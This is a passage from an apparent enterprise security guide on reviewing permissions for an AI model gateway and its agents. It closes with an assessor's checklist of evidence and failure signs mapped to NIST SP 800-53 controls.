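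The eight permission sets reduce this to one line per employee. Managers can focus on people whose set has changed since the last review and on permissions with no recorded use in the log. An unused permission may still be needed for a yearly task, so its holder should have a chance to explain.

Reviewers should examine attribute values, such as clearances, as well as the resulting access. For agents, they can compare each grant with the logged calls and confirm that the responsible employee still works at the company and wants the agent to keep running.

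### A checklist for an assessor

SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The last column lists its closest controls, none of which requires mutation tests or proofs.

| What to assess | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure | SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls can't avoid the gateway | A live attempt to call a provider directly with an old team key | The model answers | AC-3, SC-7 |
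| The rules match the company's intent | Expected results that the responsible departments have approved | Someone produced the expected results by running the same rules | AC-3, CM-3(2) |
| The tests detect mistakes | A mutation report that explains every undetected mutant | All tests pass after a swap to permit-overrides | SA-11 |
| Staff control changes to the rules | A list of requests that the latest version newly permits, with the author and approver | One person wrote and approved the change, or nobody can produce the list | CM-3, CM-4, AC-5 |
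| Attributes are reliable | The source, owner and maximum age of each attribute, and a sample checked against original records | A dismissed employee is still active, or an attribute has no source | AC-16 |
| Agents have their own identities and limits | A token from a recent call, and the agent's current grant | The token identifies only the employee, or several agents share a key | IA-9, AC-6 |
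| Failures don't open access | The record of a test in which staff stopped the decision point | The security model still accepts calls | SC-24 |
| The log can explain a decision | A reconstruction of one call that the assessor chooses | The user, rule version, attribute values or model used is missing | AU-3, AU-12 |
| Logs don't expose prompts | The log's location, readers, retention period and a sample of entries | Staff with public clearance can read confidential text | AU-9, AU-11 |
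| Reviews lead to changes | Permissions removed after the last review, with the dates on which access ended | Managers approved every line, or removed permissions still work | AC-2, AC-6(7) |
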